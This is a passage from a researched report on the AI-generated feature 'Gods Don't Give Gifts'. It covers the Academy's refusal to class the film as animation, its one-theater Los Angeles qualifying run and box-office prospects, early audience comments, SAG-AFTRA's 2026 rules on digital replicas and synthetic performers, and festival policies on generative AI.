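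The "animated film" label is useful because exhibitors have shown animated films for a century and don't expect them to have actors in front of a camera. It does less to bring in an audience, because the animated films that fill American theaters are mostly for families, who won't come to an R-rated anthology about transhumanism. The label also became harder to defend in November, when the Academy refused to call the film animation, since an exhibitor who looks the film up will quickly find that ruling. Cheng's article, published before the ruling was known, already put "animated film" in quotation marks under its headline. The publicity also works against the pitch, because exhibitors read the news and the film has been covered mostly for being made with AI.

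The pitch also gives theater owners no evidence that anyone nearby wants to see the film, though it may reassure those who fear complaints. Fischbach showed local demand by asking his fans to request his own film at their local theaters. He initially expected to open in about 60 independent theaters, but so many fans made requests that AMC, Regal and Cinemark all booked it, and the total rose to 3,015. A manager who gets 40 requests knows roughly where those people live and can then use advance sales to see whether they are buying tickets.

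## The Academy's ruling that the film is not animation

The Academy left *Gods Don't Give Gifts* off its list of films eligible for the animated feature Oscar, published on 23 November 2026. A committee of the Animation Branch, the Academy's section for animators, had found that the film did not meet the category's definition of animation, which requires that people create the movement. The ruling doesn't ban AI from the Oscars, and the film can still compete in other categories.

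### The rules for the 99th Oscars

The 99th Academy Awards cover films released in 2026. The Academy applies general rules to every film and separate rules to each category. Cartoon Contender's *Gods Don't Give Gifts* (2026), an article by the awards writer Nick Spake, quotes from both sets of rules.

The category rules define an animated film as one in which someone gives characters or objects "the illusion of life" by creating their movement "by any human means". Animation of the main subject or subjects must also appear in at least 75 percent of the running time, excluding credits. Spake names three films that the Academy disqualified under this test, *Arthur and the Invisibles*, *Yogi Bear* and *The Smurfs*, all of which mixed animation with live action.

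The 75 percent test makes little difference to London's film. AI generated every image, so either nearly all of the film counts as animation or almost none of it does. The test would matter more for a mixed production. If a studio used AI to generate the main characters' movement in a fifth of a feature and had animators do the rest, the film would presumably pass.

Under the general rules, using generative AI will "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination", and each branch is supposed to consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship". In *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (1 May 2026), the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences also reserved the right to ask filmmakers for more information about their use of AI and about human authorship.

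The same announcement set firmer limits for acting and screenwriting. An acting role is eligible only if the film's legal billing credits it and it was "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent". Screenplays must be "human-authored". The animation rules have no comparable sentence, according to Spake, so the branch had to judge London's film by a definition that doesn't mention AI.

### From submission to ruling

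In his 12 October article, Spake cited a Variety report that Fable would submit the film for best animated feature and promote it with billboards and advance screenings for Academy members. He was certain that it would not be nominated, because animators generally hate AI. But he thought its eligibility was an open question and called the definition of animation "too vague". Filmmakers must explain to the branch how their film qualifies as animation, so Fable had a chance to make its case.

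The final deadline for submissions was 12 November, three weeks before the film opened. According to Inquisitr's *Academy lists Toy Story 5 among record 38 animated Oscar contenders* (2026), some films on the Academy's list still needed a qualifying release, so the late opening doesn't explain why the Academy left this one out.

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category* lists 38 titles, three more than the previous record. They include *Coyote vs. Acme*, a mix of live action and animation that some people had expected to fail the 75 percent test.

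Cartoon Contender's *2027 Oscars* (2026), published the same day, cited an IndieWire report that the branch had rejected London's film under the "human means" definition. It added that Fable planned to appeal and would continue its awards campaign regardless. Popular AI, which also relied on IndieWire, attributed the ruling to the branch's committee. In its rules for the 97th awards, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences (2024) gave that committee the right to settle all eligibility questions.

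The Academy gave no detailed reasons for its ruling, according to *O primeiro filme feito com IA não participará do Oscar* (Martins, 2026). Martins thinks it is clear that the film was ruled out because software calculated the movement from the crew's prompts and no illustrators drew it frame by frame. This is probably right, but it is her reading of the rule, and the committee may have seen production details that Fable has not made public.

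### Whether Fable appealed

Saatchi responded to the ruling in a statement to Screen Daily, which Camp quotes. He said it was up to the Academy where AI fits and that the debate would long outlast this film, "but we respect their decisions". This sounds like acceptance, but according to several reports, he was planning an appeal.

Reports of a planned appeal began on 23 November. El Khyat (2026), in *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race*, repeated them on 26 November, and Popular AI attributed the plan to both Saatchi and London on 29 November. On 6 December, Camp quoted the Screen Daily statement and described it as a response to the ruling, but did not date it. Saatchi may therefore have made the statement on the day he announced the appeal, or later, after dropping the plan.

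The two statements are compatible, because a producer can respect a committee and still ask it to reconsider. Saatchi also had a good reason to be polite, since he wanted Academy members to vote for the film in other categories. But neither Inquisitr on 4 December nor Camp on 6 December mentions an appeal, so the reporting up to then supports only an intention to file one.

### Did people create the movement?

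According to El Khyat, Saatchi argues that the filmmakers used AI as a creative tool and did not replace human creativity with it. The rule's wording gives him some support. Pencils, puppets and computer programs are all human means of creating movement, the word "any" is broad, and the Academy could have excluded generative AI by name.

Conventional computer animation also leaves much of the movement to software. An animator poses a character at certain moments, and the program works out the positions in between. Hair, cloth and water are usually simulated. Pixar films made this way still count as animated, so the rule can't require a person to decide every movement.

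Fable can also point to its crew. Spake notes that the film's IMDb credits include visual leads, designers and animation leads. They planned each shot and rejected the versions that went wrong, so people decided what each movement was for and approved the result. Fable could add that if AI tools are not supposed to harm a film's chances, the Academy shouldn't exclude a film because an AI tool produced its movement.

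The main argument against eligibility is that the definition concerns movement, while much of Fable's evidence concerns other parts of the film. Even if people did all the writing, voices, music and editing, that would not affect whether the film qualifies. A prompt describes a movement, but the model produces it, including the timing and the path of each limb. Choosing among versions is creative work, but it is not the same as creating the movement, just as a director who picks the best take is not credited with the actor's performance.

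The comparison with simulated hair and cloth has a similar weakness. Animators leave secondary movement to software but do the acting themselves, such as deciding how a character hesitates or turns away from somebody. In London's film, the model also supplied much of the acting.

Fable's position also requires "human means" to include writing a prompt and approving the result. On that reading, the word "human" would exclude almost nothing, since someone has to request and accept every shot in every film.

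The general rule on AI doesn't make the film eligible for the animation category either. It covers how voters should treat AI when they judge an entry, but the branch first has to decide whether the entry belongs in the category. The Academy excludes live-action films from the category without treating the use of cameras as a fault, and it can exclude films with generated movement on the same basis.

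On the whole, the committee's reading fits the wording better. Fable could best challenge it with evidence that the animation leads controlled the movement more directly than the public accounts suggest, for example by drawing key poses for the model to follow. Martins describes a production without a conventional animation team, in which generative models worked from a large collection of visual references. Reference pictures can fix a character's appearance but give much less control over its movement.

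The ruling also allows for films that use AI in other ways. Spake mentions Pixar's *Elemental*, which used neural style transfer, a machine learning technique that changes the look of an image, on its fire characters. Pixar's animators still moved the characters, so the film would pass the "human means" test. The Academy's position is therefore much narrower than the Manchester Animation Festival's ban on generative AI films from 2027, which Lang (2026) reported in *Manchester Animation Festival Bans GenAI Films, Awards 'In Waves'*.

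A film would be harder to classify if animators drew the key poses and a model generated everything in between, because the definition gives little guidance on how much of the movement a person must create.

### *Apollo 10½* and motion capture

The Animation Branch has changed its mind about a film before. In 2022 it rejected Richard Linklater's *Apollo 10½: A Space Age Childhood*, objecting to its use of live action. The Netflix film was made partly by rotoscoping, in which artists draw over live-action footage. Linklater appealed in a letter to the committee and the branch's governors, which No Film School published. He got no reply at first, according to Animation World Network.

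The filmmakers argued that less than 20 percent of the film used rotoscoping, and only for the characters' outlines. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences reversed its decision and included the film in its list of eligible animated features for the 95th awards. The film was not nominated, but Spake reports that its producer, Tommy Pallotta, still considered the reversal a victory.

Fable has some hope because this precedent shows that the committee will reconsider when filmmakers explain their methods. But the argument that worked for Linklater would hurt London. Cartoon Brew's *Filmmakers React As Academy Claims 'Apollo 10 1/2' Isn't An Animated Film* included a defense of the film stressing that animators had drawn the motion frame by frame and that it was "not a side effect of some hidden software or automatic process". Linklater's team had to show that people created more of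 the movement than the committee believed, while Fable would have to persuade the committee that a process much like the one Linklater's defenders said he hadn't used also counts as human means.

Motion capture is a closer comparison. Sensors or cameras record an actor's movements, and a computer transfers them to a digital character. According to Spake, Robert Zemeckis's *The Polar Express* and his other motion-capture features met resistance similar to what Linklater's films faced. Cartoon Brew reported that the Academy later addressed the technique in its rules. By the 97th awards, the rules stated that motion capture is not by itself an animation technique.

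The movement in a motion-capture film comes from a person, and the Academy still wanted animators to do more with it. London's film has a weaker claim to be animation because its characters' movement comes from neither an actor nor an animator. Fable could reply that "any human means" is broad enough to include motion capture and that the branch should now be more generous. But a generated shot, unlike a motion-capture shot, usually has no identifiable person who made the movement.

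Makers of later AI films might improve their chances of qualifying as animation by filming actors and using a model to transfer their movements to generated characters. They could then at least identify who performed each movement and when. They would still face the old dispute over motion capture, and might lose it, but they would have a better argument than Fable has now.

### The qualifying run

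A feature needs a qualifying theatrical release between 1 January and 31 December 2026 to compete in any of the main categories. The wide release on 22 January 2027 is too late, so the film's eligibility depends on its week-long run in Los Angeles.

The Academy usually requires a film to run for seven consecutive days in one commercial theater, with paid admission and at least three showings a day, including one that starts between 6 and 10 p.m. Drive-ins no longer count, and the theater must be in one of six metropolitan areas, which Animation Magazine's *New Oscars Rules Link Animation & International Feature Eligibility* (2024) listed for the 97th awards as Los Angeles County, New York City, the San Francisco Bay Area, Chicago, Atlanta and Dallas-Fort Worth.

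The announced run, from 4 to 10 December, lasts seven days, the minimum required, and the Laemmle NoHo 7 is in Los Angeles County, so the dates and location meet the conditions. On 6 December the run still had four days left, and the theater also had to hold enough showings each day.

The Academy can be strict about such details. It disqualified *Kiss the Future*, a documentary produced by Matt Damon and Ben Affleck, because one theater was outside a qualifying area by less than 30 miles. That theater had given the film the required number of showings, and the film had screened hundreds of times overall. The producers appealed and lost.

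### The categories still open

According to El Khyat, Fable also entered the film for directing, adapted screenplay and visual effects. The final deadline for these general categories was 12 November, so Fable could not enter any more of them after the list came out.

The screenplay has the clearest claim to eligibility, since the rule requires only human authorship and London and Jacob Batchelor wrote it. It was presumably entered as an adaptation because it originated in London's online videos.

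The film would be an odder fit for the visual effects category. The branch holds its "bake-off" presentations from 8 to 10 January 2027, and Academy members must watch three-minute "before and after" reels from the event before the final vote. These reels normally show what the camera recorded and what the effects artists added or changed. London's film has no camera footage, so Fable would have to show something else as the "before", perhaps reference pictures or rejected versions.

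Animated features can also compete for Best Picture, according to an Academy statement quoted in *Oscars 2027* (Lang, 2026), and a film can still enter without the animation label. The release dates may be a bigger obstacle. Starting with films released in 2024, the Academy required a further week in ten of the 50 largest US markets within 45 days of the first release. If the first release is on 4 December, that period ends on 18 January, four days before London's wide release. The Academy gave late-year films a separate deadline of 24 January that season, but a week that starts on 22 January ends on the 28th. Unless the Academy has relaxed these terms, or Fable opens the film in more cities earlier, the film probably won't qualify.

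El Khyat doesn't mention any acting entries. Popular AI points out that the animation ruling doesn't settle how the Academy would treat a role like Grimes's, which combines a recorded voice with generated movement.

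## The Los Angeles opening: screens, ticket sales and reviews

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened at a single theater on Friday, 4 December 2026, and the first reports on the opening gave no ticket sales figures. Two days later, Camp found a few audience comments but no critics' reviews. Some large chains have reportedly agreed to show the film after its wider release begins on 22 January 2027, but the reports don't name them.

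The seven-screen Laemmle NoHo 7 belongs to Laemmle Theatres, a family-owned Los Angeles chain that mostly shows independent and foreign films. Neither Inquisitr nor Camp mentions how many screens showed London's film, or how often. A run must include at least 21 showings over the week to meet the Academy's conditions.

### From December to January

Early reports treated 4 December as the date of the full release. On 12 October Cartoon Contender expected the film to be the first fully AI feature with a "general theatrical release" in the United States. On 5 November Cheng compared the December opening with the hits by Fischbach, Barker and Parsons, which opened nationwide. Takahashi was less specific that day, writing that the film would run in US cinemas from 4 December, which would also fit a release that started in one city and spread.

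The January date had appeared by 20 November on the Gods Don't Give Gifts screening-request page, which the filmmakers apparently run. On the day of the Los Angeles opening, AceShowbiz's *Zack London's Gods Don't Give Gifts Gets New Trailer* (2026) called 22 January a "new theatrical release date". That suggests a postponement, but AceShowbiz produced the article with AI assistance and gave no reason for the change. Fable may instead have planned two stages from the start and said little about the second.

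The January date was already online when the Academy published its list on 23 November, so the Academy's ruling probably didn't cause the change. Fable could have heard the result privately before then, but there are simpler explanations. The Oscar campaign needed only a short run before the end of the year, and Fable needed time to persuade exhibitors. A wide release in December would also have competed for screens with *Dune: Part Three*, a much bigger science fiction film.

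CBS News covered the opening for a national audience, but a viewer in Chicago had to wait seven weeks to see the film. Some of those people will have forgotten about it by January, and Fable will have to pay to remind them or hope for a second round of news coverage.

### What the chains have promised

According to Inquisitr, The Hollywood Reporter wrote that some big chains have said they will play the film. This is encouraging for Fable, since AMC refused an AI short in February, but the commitment is weak because a chain with hundreds of theaters could keep its word by booking the film in ten. Chains usually settle showtimes shortly before a film opens and can quickly cut them if it sells badly.

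Cartoon Contender reports that Gods Don't Give Gifts is the first AI film to receive a rating from the Motion Picture Association, the trade body that runs the American rating system. Ratings are voluntary, but large cinema chains are often reluctant to book an unrated film.

The screening-request page suggests how Fable and London hope to win over the rest. Visitors vote for a screening in their city by entering an email address, country and city. The page shows a live map of demand and ranks the cities with the most votes and the "ambassadors", the fans who have recruited the most other voters. Everyone who votes unlocks a secret clip from the film.

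This resembles the campaign for *Iron Lung*, in which Fischbach's fans asked their local theaters to show his film. The votes could provide the evidence of local demand that Saatchi's pitch to exhibitors lacks. Voters can also sign up for screening alerts, so the filmmakers can write to them when tickets go on sale.

But voting is free, and the clip is a reason to vote even for someone who doesn't intend to buy a ticket. Votes are limited to one per email address, but a fan with several addresses can vote more than once. The postal code is optional, so a vote from a city as large as Los Angeles may not help much in choosing a theater. London's fans send their requests to the filmmakers, who have an interest in presenting the totals favorably, whereas Fischbach's fans asked theaters directly. An exhibitor would have good reason to trust advance ticket sales more than votes.

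The page also makes it less clear what "wide release" will mean. Inquisitr uses that term for 22 January, but the page says a worldwide release *begins* on that date and "where it plays first is up to the people who show up". The filmmakers will focus first on the cities with the most requests. This sounds more like a gradual expansion than an opening in a thousand theaters on one day.

If the release is worldwide, London's followers outside the United States may be able to buy tickets too. That would raise the film's total ticket sales more than its average per theater, because reaching them means booking more theaters in more countries.

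### Ticket sales

Inquisitr reported on the opening on 4 December, and Camp's article appeared on Sunday afternoon, before the first weekend was over. Neither report gives ticket sales, so as of 6 December their coverage does not allow a comparison with the opening of *Iron Lung*.

The film's ticket sales may never be made public. Box office databases depend largely on distributors and theaters to report takings, and a distributor can keep them private, as Netflix has for many of its theatrical releases. Some producers also rent a screen for a qualifying run, which is known as four-walling. They pay the theater a fixed fee and keep the ticket money, and they have little reason to publish a poor result. Inquisitr and Camp don't describe Fable's arrangement with Laemmle.

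Fable has a reason to publish good sales figures, because it is still trying to convince exhibitors. If it has said nothing about the Los Angeles sales by mid-January, that will be mild evidence that they were weak.

A strong result would be less informative than it looks, partly because one screen can sell only so many tickets. Suppose the film played three times a day in a 100-seat auditorium at $12 a ticket:

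- First weekend: 100 seats × 9 showings × $12 = $10,800
- Full week: 100 seats × 21 showings × $12 = $25,200

Selling out the whole week would take 2,100 people, or 0.14 percent of London's 1.5 million Instagram followers. If half of those followers are American and are distributed like the US population, about 22,000 live in Los Angeles County, which has about 3 percent of that population. A tenth of them could fill every seat. The number of followers there is probably higher, because so many people in the county work in film or technology. The crew's friends, Academy members and curious competitors might also come.

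In December all of these people had to go to the same theater. In January they will have several to choose from if the chains book the film around the city. Most American theaters also have far fewer of these people nearby. The per-theater average would therefore fall even if interest stayed the same.

Two films from 2025 show how far it can fall. *The Friend*, about a writer who inherits a Great Dane, opened in two theaters, and the comedy *Friendship* opened in six. Each later expanded to more than 1,200 theaters. The table draws on *The Friend (2025)* and *Friendship (2025)* from The Numbers, which give the ratio of each film's domestic total to its biggest weekend. The amounts marked "about" are calculated from these figures.

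| | *The Friend* | *Friendship* |
|---|---|---|
| Theaters at opening | 2 | 6 |
| Opening weekend | $67,629 | $451,904 |
| Per-theater average, opening weekend | About $33,800 | About $75,300 |
| Most theaters at any point | 1,237 | 1,293 |
| Biggest weekend | About $1.7 million | About $5.2 million |
| Per-theater average, biggest weekend | About $1,350 or more | About $4,000 or more |
| Domestic total | About $4 million | $16.2 million |

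The averages for the biggest weekend are minimums because they are calculated using each film's largest number of theaters. If the films were in that many theaters that weekend, both films' averages had fallen by about 95 percent.

The opening averages were of some use as a guide. *Friendship* opened with more than twice the per-theater average of *The Friend* and ended up with four times its total. But an exhibitor who expected anything close to $33,800 from *The Friend* would have taken in far less.

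If London's film sold out its first weekend in the example and its average then fell by 95 percent, it would go from $10,800 to $540 per theater, less than *Iron Lung* made in its fourth weekend. Two films aren't enough to establish a rule, and $10,800 would understate demand if a small auditorium had to turn people away. Still, the film could sell out the NoHo 7 for a weekend and do poorly nationally. Empty seats there would be better evidence of how it would do nationally, since it is unlikely to find a more favorable city.

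### The first audience comments

Camp reported on 6 December that no critics' reviews had surfaced and that he expected some when the film gets a wide release. TheWrap and Variety both reviewed *Dreams of Violets* at Tribeca, so critics seem interested in AI features. Many publications wait to review a film until most of their readers can see it. Only two days had passed without a review, which is too short a time to indicate anything about the film's quality.

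In his original article, Camp calls the film's audience reviews on Rotten Tomatoes mixed and quotes three, one hostile, one admiring and one in between. The table sorts the reviewers' remarks by subject.

| Subject | Hostile comment | Admiring comment | In-between comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | "Bad visuals" | Effort evident in each character and scene | "Mostly beautiful" |
| Story | Poor script, no logic | "Deeply resonant" | "Truly lacking" |
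| Pacing | "Boring" | No remark | Boring, sleepy at times |
| Voices | No remark | Voice actors help create a real connection | No remark |
| AI in general | Perhaps "Never do this again" | Those who call the film slop miss the point | Loves AI content |

Camp warns that it is impossible to know whether these people attended a screening. The third mentions watching the film in a theater, which is some evidence, but that detail is easy to invent. Rotten Tomatoes marks reviews by people whose ticket purchases it can confirm, but Camp doesn't mention whether any of the three had that mark. The first people to post about a film like this are also likely to include devoted fans and opponents of AI. Three comments picked by a reporter can show what sort of complaints exist, but not how common they are.

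The mixed comment is the most useful because its author likes AI content and thought the film mostly looked good but was still bored, so prejudice against the technology can't explain the reaction. The hostile reviewer also found the film boring and badly written. Both therefore blame the script, which people wrote, so a better video generator would not fix the problem. Bumbray had a similar complaint about *Hell Grind*, although he was much harder on its images.

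The film's structure may be part of the problem. AceShowbiz describes four shorts, which follow a scientist obsessed with the next stage of human evolution, an android chasing one warm memory, a fighter in a rigged game and an aristocrat who wants to feel awe one last time. An ancient, omniscient AI frames the stories, and a street preacher connects them. In this world, people can move their minds between bodies and trade in memories, and death is no longer final.

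The film runs 107 minutes, so each story gets less than 27, even before subtracting the frame and the credits. That leaves little time to explain such a world and make viewers care about a new character, which might account for the complaint about logic. It is also hard to build suspense when a character may be able to come back from the dead. London's followers already know the setting from his clips, so they may find the film easier to follow than newcomers will. If so, comments from a theater full of his fans would overstate how well audiences will receive the film in January.

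But the images may also have caused the boredom. Viewers tend to lose interest in a character whose face doesn't respond convincingly, and they may blame the writing. The admiring reviewer felt a real connection and credited the voice actors as well as the work on the characters and scenes. Neither the voices nor the writing came from AI, so the favorable comment is only partly about the generated images.

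### Opinions of AI films in general

Much of the hostility before the release was directed at AI films in general. Stereogum's *Of Course Grimes Is In The First AI Film* (2026) appeared a month before the opening and argued that some filmmakers had "humiliated themselves by experimenting with AI". Its example was Steven Soderbergh's documentary about John Lennon, which critics had panned at Cannes earlier in the year. A bad documentary about a musician is poor evidence about a science fiction anthology by somebody else. The article also complained that London's trailer was incomprehensible, which is more relevant because it concerns this film and resembles later comments about its story.

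Cheng reported that many younger viewers dislike the idea of AI-generated movies, and suggested that the film could test how receptive audiences are to them. Ticket sales may not measure this well. Someone who tells a pollster they would never watch an AI movie might still go because a friend follows Gossip Goblin, and someone with no objection might stay home because the film doesn't interest them.

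Survey results would depend heavily on how the question was worded. "Would you watch an AI-generated movie?" and "Would you watch a movie that people wrote, voiced and scored, with images made using AI?" both describe London's film, but the second would probably get a warmer response. It is also close to what Saatchi has been telling exhibitors. A question about this film, with the trailer and a ticket price, would predict sales better than either.

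Because the film is rated R, the January release will be a better test of how young adults respond to it than of how teenagers do. If the film opens widely enough, the research firm CinemaScore may poll its audience on the first night. CinemaScore surveys people as they attend, so its results would not have the main weakness of the Rotten Tomatoes comments. They would still leave out people who stayed away because they disliked the idea of an AI film.

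## How unions and filmmakers have responded

By 6 December 2026, two days after the opening, no statement about *Gods Don't Give Gifts* had turned up from SAG-AFTRA, the union for American film and television actors, or from the Animation Guild. Inquisitr and Popular AI don't quote the Writers Guild, the Directors Guild or IATSE, the main union for film crews, in their reports on the film, though neither seems to have sought union views. Most people who have responded to the film by name are journalists and admirers of London.

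In September 2025, SAG-AFTRA issued a statement criticizing Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "actor", for having "no life experience to draw from, no emotion" and said audiences weren't interested in such content. The New York Sun's *AI 'Actor' Tilly Norwood to Lead First Feature Film* (2026) quoted the statement again in July. The complaint about emotion would only partly fit London's film, because human actors voice all the characters. The union could still object that the visible performances are AI-generated, but there is no record of it making that argument about this film. A one-theater release by a small company may not have been a priority.

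### What SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract requires

The union's current film and television contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Members ratified it with 91.4 percent in favor, according to Screen Daily. It applies to "covered" productions, whose producers have agreed to its terms. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) includes many of the contract's AI rules. The association issued the summary on 11 May, before the vote, and warned that it might contain errors.

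A digital replica is a digital copy of an identifiable performer's voice or likeness. Under the contract, a replica is employment-based if the producer makes it from a performer working on the picture, for example by scanning them. It is independently created if the producer did not make it, as with a copy that an actor already owned.

Producers already needed consent to use an independently created replica, but they could negotiate any price. They must now pay at least an actor's minimum daily rate. They also owe residuals, which are payments for reusing a film, if the actor would have earned residuals for giving the same performance in person.

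Several other changes address loopholes in the older rules. Producers can now make a replica from a film's ordinary footage without scanning anyone, so the contract treats such a replica as employment-based too. Under the contract, producers may use a replica to alter a performance without asking the actor again, provided they stay within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". "Scripted" now refers to a script that the actor had received by the last day of performing the scene, so a producer can't write new lines afterwards and treat them as part of the original agreement.

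For films that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027, producers will need consent to dub an actor into another language with a replica. To scan an actor, they must have a business reason that they can explain, although they don't have to volunteer it. During a strike, they can't use a replica for work that the actor could have refused to do. They must also limit access to replicas and protect them from copying.

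The contract has weaker rules on training AI models. If an outside company pays a producer for the right to train a publicly available generator on union performances, the producer must notify the union and, if asked, discuss the license, including any payment. Actors cannot veto the license, at least according to the agents' summary.

### The rules for synthetic performers

A synthetic performer is a generated character that looks human but isn't recognizable as any real person. Before the negotiations, people expected SAG-AFTRA to ask for what became known as the "Tilly Tax", which would have required a producer who used a synthetic performer to pay a union actor's wage into a compensation fund. Two studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*) that the studios would not consider it because they still saw synthetic performers as hypothetical.

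The two sides instead agreed that the producer must notify the union and bargain with it. The producer must also show that the synthetic performer brings "significant additional value" to the film compared with both an actor in person and a digital replica. If the producer and the union can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed what an actor would have earned.

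TheWrap reports that the contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's executive director, thinks the vagueness will help, because a company that can't predict an arbitrator's decision is taking a risk. He also expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which producers would have to allow for when they book actors and soundstages. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer, sees an advantage in the two sides working out the rules on real projects.

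The delay should deter a studio that is paying for a soundstage, but it would matter much less to a company generating a whole film. London's team spent a year on its film and had no shoot to postpone. Crabtree-Ireland also says that using a synthetic performer could be justified if the character is synthetic, and London's film features an android and an omniscient AI.

The definition of a synthetic character is a bigger limitation. According to the agents' summary, a character counts as synthetic only if the producer has hired nobody for the role and no natural person voices it. If the contract covered the recent AI films, it would apply to their human-looking characters roughly as follows.

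| Generated character | Example | Treatment under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizable as a real performer | Grimes's aristocrat | Digital replica, with rules on consent and use |
| Not recognizable, with a generated voice | Characters in *Sanxingdui: Future Past* | Synthetic, with notice, bargaining and possible arbitration |
| Not recognizable, with an actor's voice | Probably most human characters in London's film | Neither, so only the actor's terms for voice work apply |

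A producer could therefore hire an actor for a few hours of voice recording, generate the rest of the performance and avoid the strictest rules. The union might object that this violates the contract's principle of "strongly favoring human performances", although the producer would have used a human vocal performance. The definition is reasonable for traditional animation, where actors supply only the voice, but it offers less protection when the generated character looks like a real person.

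It isn't public whether a union agreement covered *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. Popular AI names three of the voice actors but doesn't report how the filmmakers hired them, what they earned or whether they belong to a union. Some of the team worked from Sweden and Romania, so American union terms may not have applied to much of the work.

### The Grimes cameo

Accounts of how Grimes got her part differ. In the statement Takahashi published, London said his team created the character for her. *Grimes Shows Off Her Acting Chops in New AI Movie* (Dellinger, 2026), citing Variety, reports that the role already existed. In that account, Grimes followed London on X and was enthusiastic about his work, and he asked her to take part. The writers then changed the character to suit her and dropped the British accent that all the other characters have.

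Grimes recorded her lines at home and helped design the character's mechanical-looking mask. Popular AI, citing Variety, reports that London and Grimes's spokesperson said she let the filmmakers generate her likeness without payment. It is not clear whether she was paid for the recording.

On a covered production, the filmmakers would still have needed her consent. The type of replica partly determines whether they could have used her likeness for free. If it were independently created, they would have owed her at least the daily minimum. But London's crew made the replica themselves while she was working on the film, which sounds more like an employment-based replica. The new rule for replicas made without a scan was written for those made from a film's own footage, and London's film has none. The crew may have worked from existing photographs of her, a case the agents' summary doesn't clearly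 address.

The limit on alterations would also be hard to apply. Suppose London kept Grimes's recording but regenerated the scene so that her character struck the dealer before leaving. On an ordinary film, one could compare the new version with the footage of the actor. But Grimes recorded only her voice, so the script would be the only record of the physical actions she had agreed to for her character. An actor in her position would be wise to ask for a detailed script or the right to approve the finished scene.

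The replica rules protect performers whom people can identify. Grimes is easy to identify from her voice and the publicity, despite her mask. A less famous actor whose face was half covered might also have to prove that the character looked like them.

Popular AI points out that the public accounts don't make clear what the filmmakers can do with her likeness after this film. They might need her permission for a sequel or an advertisement, or she might already have given it. If Fable sold the replica under the union contract, it would normally remain responsible for the protections unless the union approved the buyer's finances and the buyer accepted the same obligations in writing. Without a union contract, her protection would depend on her private agreement and the law.

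According to production notes described by AceShowbiz, the filmmakers expect more actors, athletes and musicians to lend their voices and likenesses to AI films. Grimes's deal is a poor guide to the terms most of them would want. She already supported the technology, and she appeared on a digital billboard in Times Square in return for a short recording session. An actor who lives on day rates gains much less from such exposure, and may find it harder to refuse if producers start expecting to use likenesses for free.

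Other AI producers have licensed likenesses, including Higgsfield, which used those of celebrities in *The Cully Hill Boys*. Based on the budget Semafor reported, the company had about $1 million left after paying for AI tokens, so the celebrities can't have received much upfront by Hollywood standards, though they may get a share of any profits.

### Directors who use AI and directors who reject it

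The director Daniel Kwan is the best-known filmmaker whom reports connect with London's work. Inquisitr lists him as a fan but gives no reasons, quotation or date, so the listing is weak evidence that he supports the feature. He may enjoy the short clips and still have doubts about AI in filmmaking.

Ash Koosha, who made *Dreams of Violets*, defended AI filmmaking while promoting his AI version of the *Odyssey*. Fstoppers quotes him as saying that AI is "a threat to nothing except distance", meaning the distance between having a story and having the means to tell it. He added that tools have never made a film worth watching, and that every good film came from a person with something urgent to say.

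The first point is persuasive for a film like *Dreams of Violets*. Koosha had left Iran, wanted to dramatize a massacre there and had almost no money, so a conventional production was hardly an option. The point is less persuasive for a company that could afford actors and a crew. His second point is much like Saatchi's claim that artistic vision is what matters. It is a reply to people who think AI films must be soulless, but not to a set dresser who fears losing work, because a director with something urgent to say might still decide not to hire one.

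Established directors have used AI too, including Steven Soderbergh in the John Lennon documentary that Stereogum mocked. After the documentary's reception at Cannes, other directors who use AI may keep quiet about it, which would make the technology look less common among filmmakers than it is.

Kane Parsons, the director of *Backrooms*, is a critic of generative AI, although he and London both built their audiences online. Opposition seems broader in animation. In Cartoon Contender, Nick Spake wrote that artists dislike AI while executives are enthusiastic about it. He predicted that many people in animation would be angry if the Academy accepted London's film. The Academy later refused to accept it. Spake was giving an informed impression rather than survey results, but animators have also protested publicly. According to Definition (2025), a group spoke out against generative AI at the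 2025 festival in Annecy, France, the leading event for animated films.

### Where festivals draw the line

On 13 November 2026 the Manchester Animation Festival in Britain announced that it would stop accepting films made with generative AI, starting with its 2027 edition. Lang quotes the festival's director, Steve Henderson, as wanting to "stand by the creatives" who make animation a human art form. Henderson said the policy put artists first and made the festival's position clear to audiences.

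Gaur (2026) reports in *Annecy, Ottawa, Manchester Programmers Weigh In On GenAI* that the rule excludes a film if a generative model "creates or alters any part of its final moving image". This clearly excludes London's film. It would also exclude a hand-drawn feature in which somebody used a generative model to repair one shot. But a hand-drawn film with AI-generated voices would apparently qualify, because the rule concerns only the moving image. An actor might find that odd, since London hired people for the voices and the hand-drawn film would not have.

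Gaur also interviewed the artistic directors of two other major animation festivals, who were less categorical. Marcel Jean of Annecy said that whether a film is animation depends on how the filmmaker uses AI. He said that telling a computer to adapt a short story in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, doesn't count. But he compared the artists now trying AI with Stan VanDerBeek and the Whitney brothers, experimental filmmakers who were among the first to use computers.

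By Jean's standard, how the crew worked would matter a lot. London's team planned each shot in detail before generating it, which is much more than giving a few commands. But the model still produced the movement, and it is unclear from Jean's comments whether planning and selection would be enough. Jean was commenting on AI in general, not judging London's film.

Chris Robinson of the Ottawa festival recalled that people were also "freaking out" when computer animation arrived, and said that animation had changed but survived. He added that computer programs had long given animators shortcuts, and that AI-generated work "for now, stands out".

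Robinson's comparison is reassuring about animation as an art form but much less so about jobs. Many people who drew by hand lost work in the change to computer animation, but computer animation still needed many animators. A video generator does part of the animator's work, so there is less reason to expect it to create as many new jobs for animators as it removes.

Most festivals surveyed in the summer of 2025 relied on disclosure instead of a ban. Definition's *AI & the craft* reports that Leeds, Banff, Cambridge and Sundance all asked filmmakers to declare their use of AI. These policies depend on honest answers. Manchester's policy does too, to some extent, because programmers may not notice a few altered frames. London's film would be easy to classify under either policy because he is open about how he made it.

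### The argument over jobs

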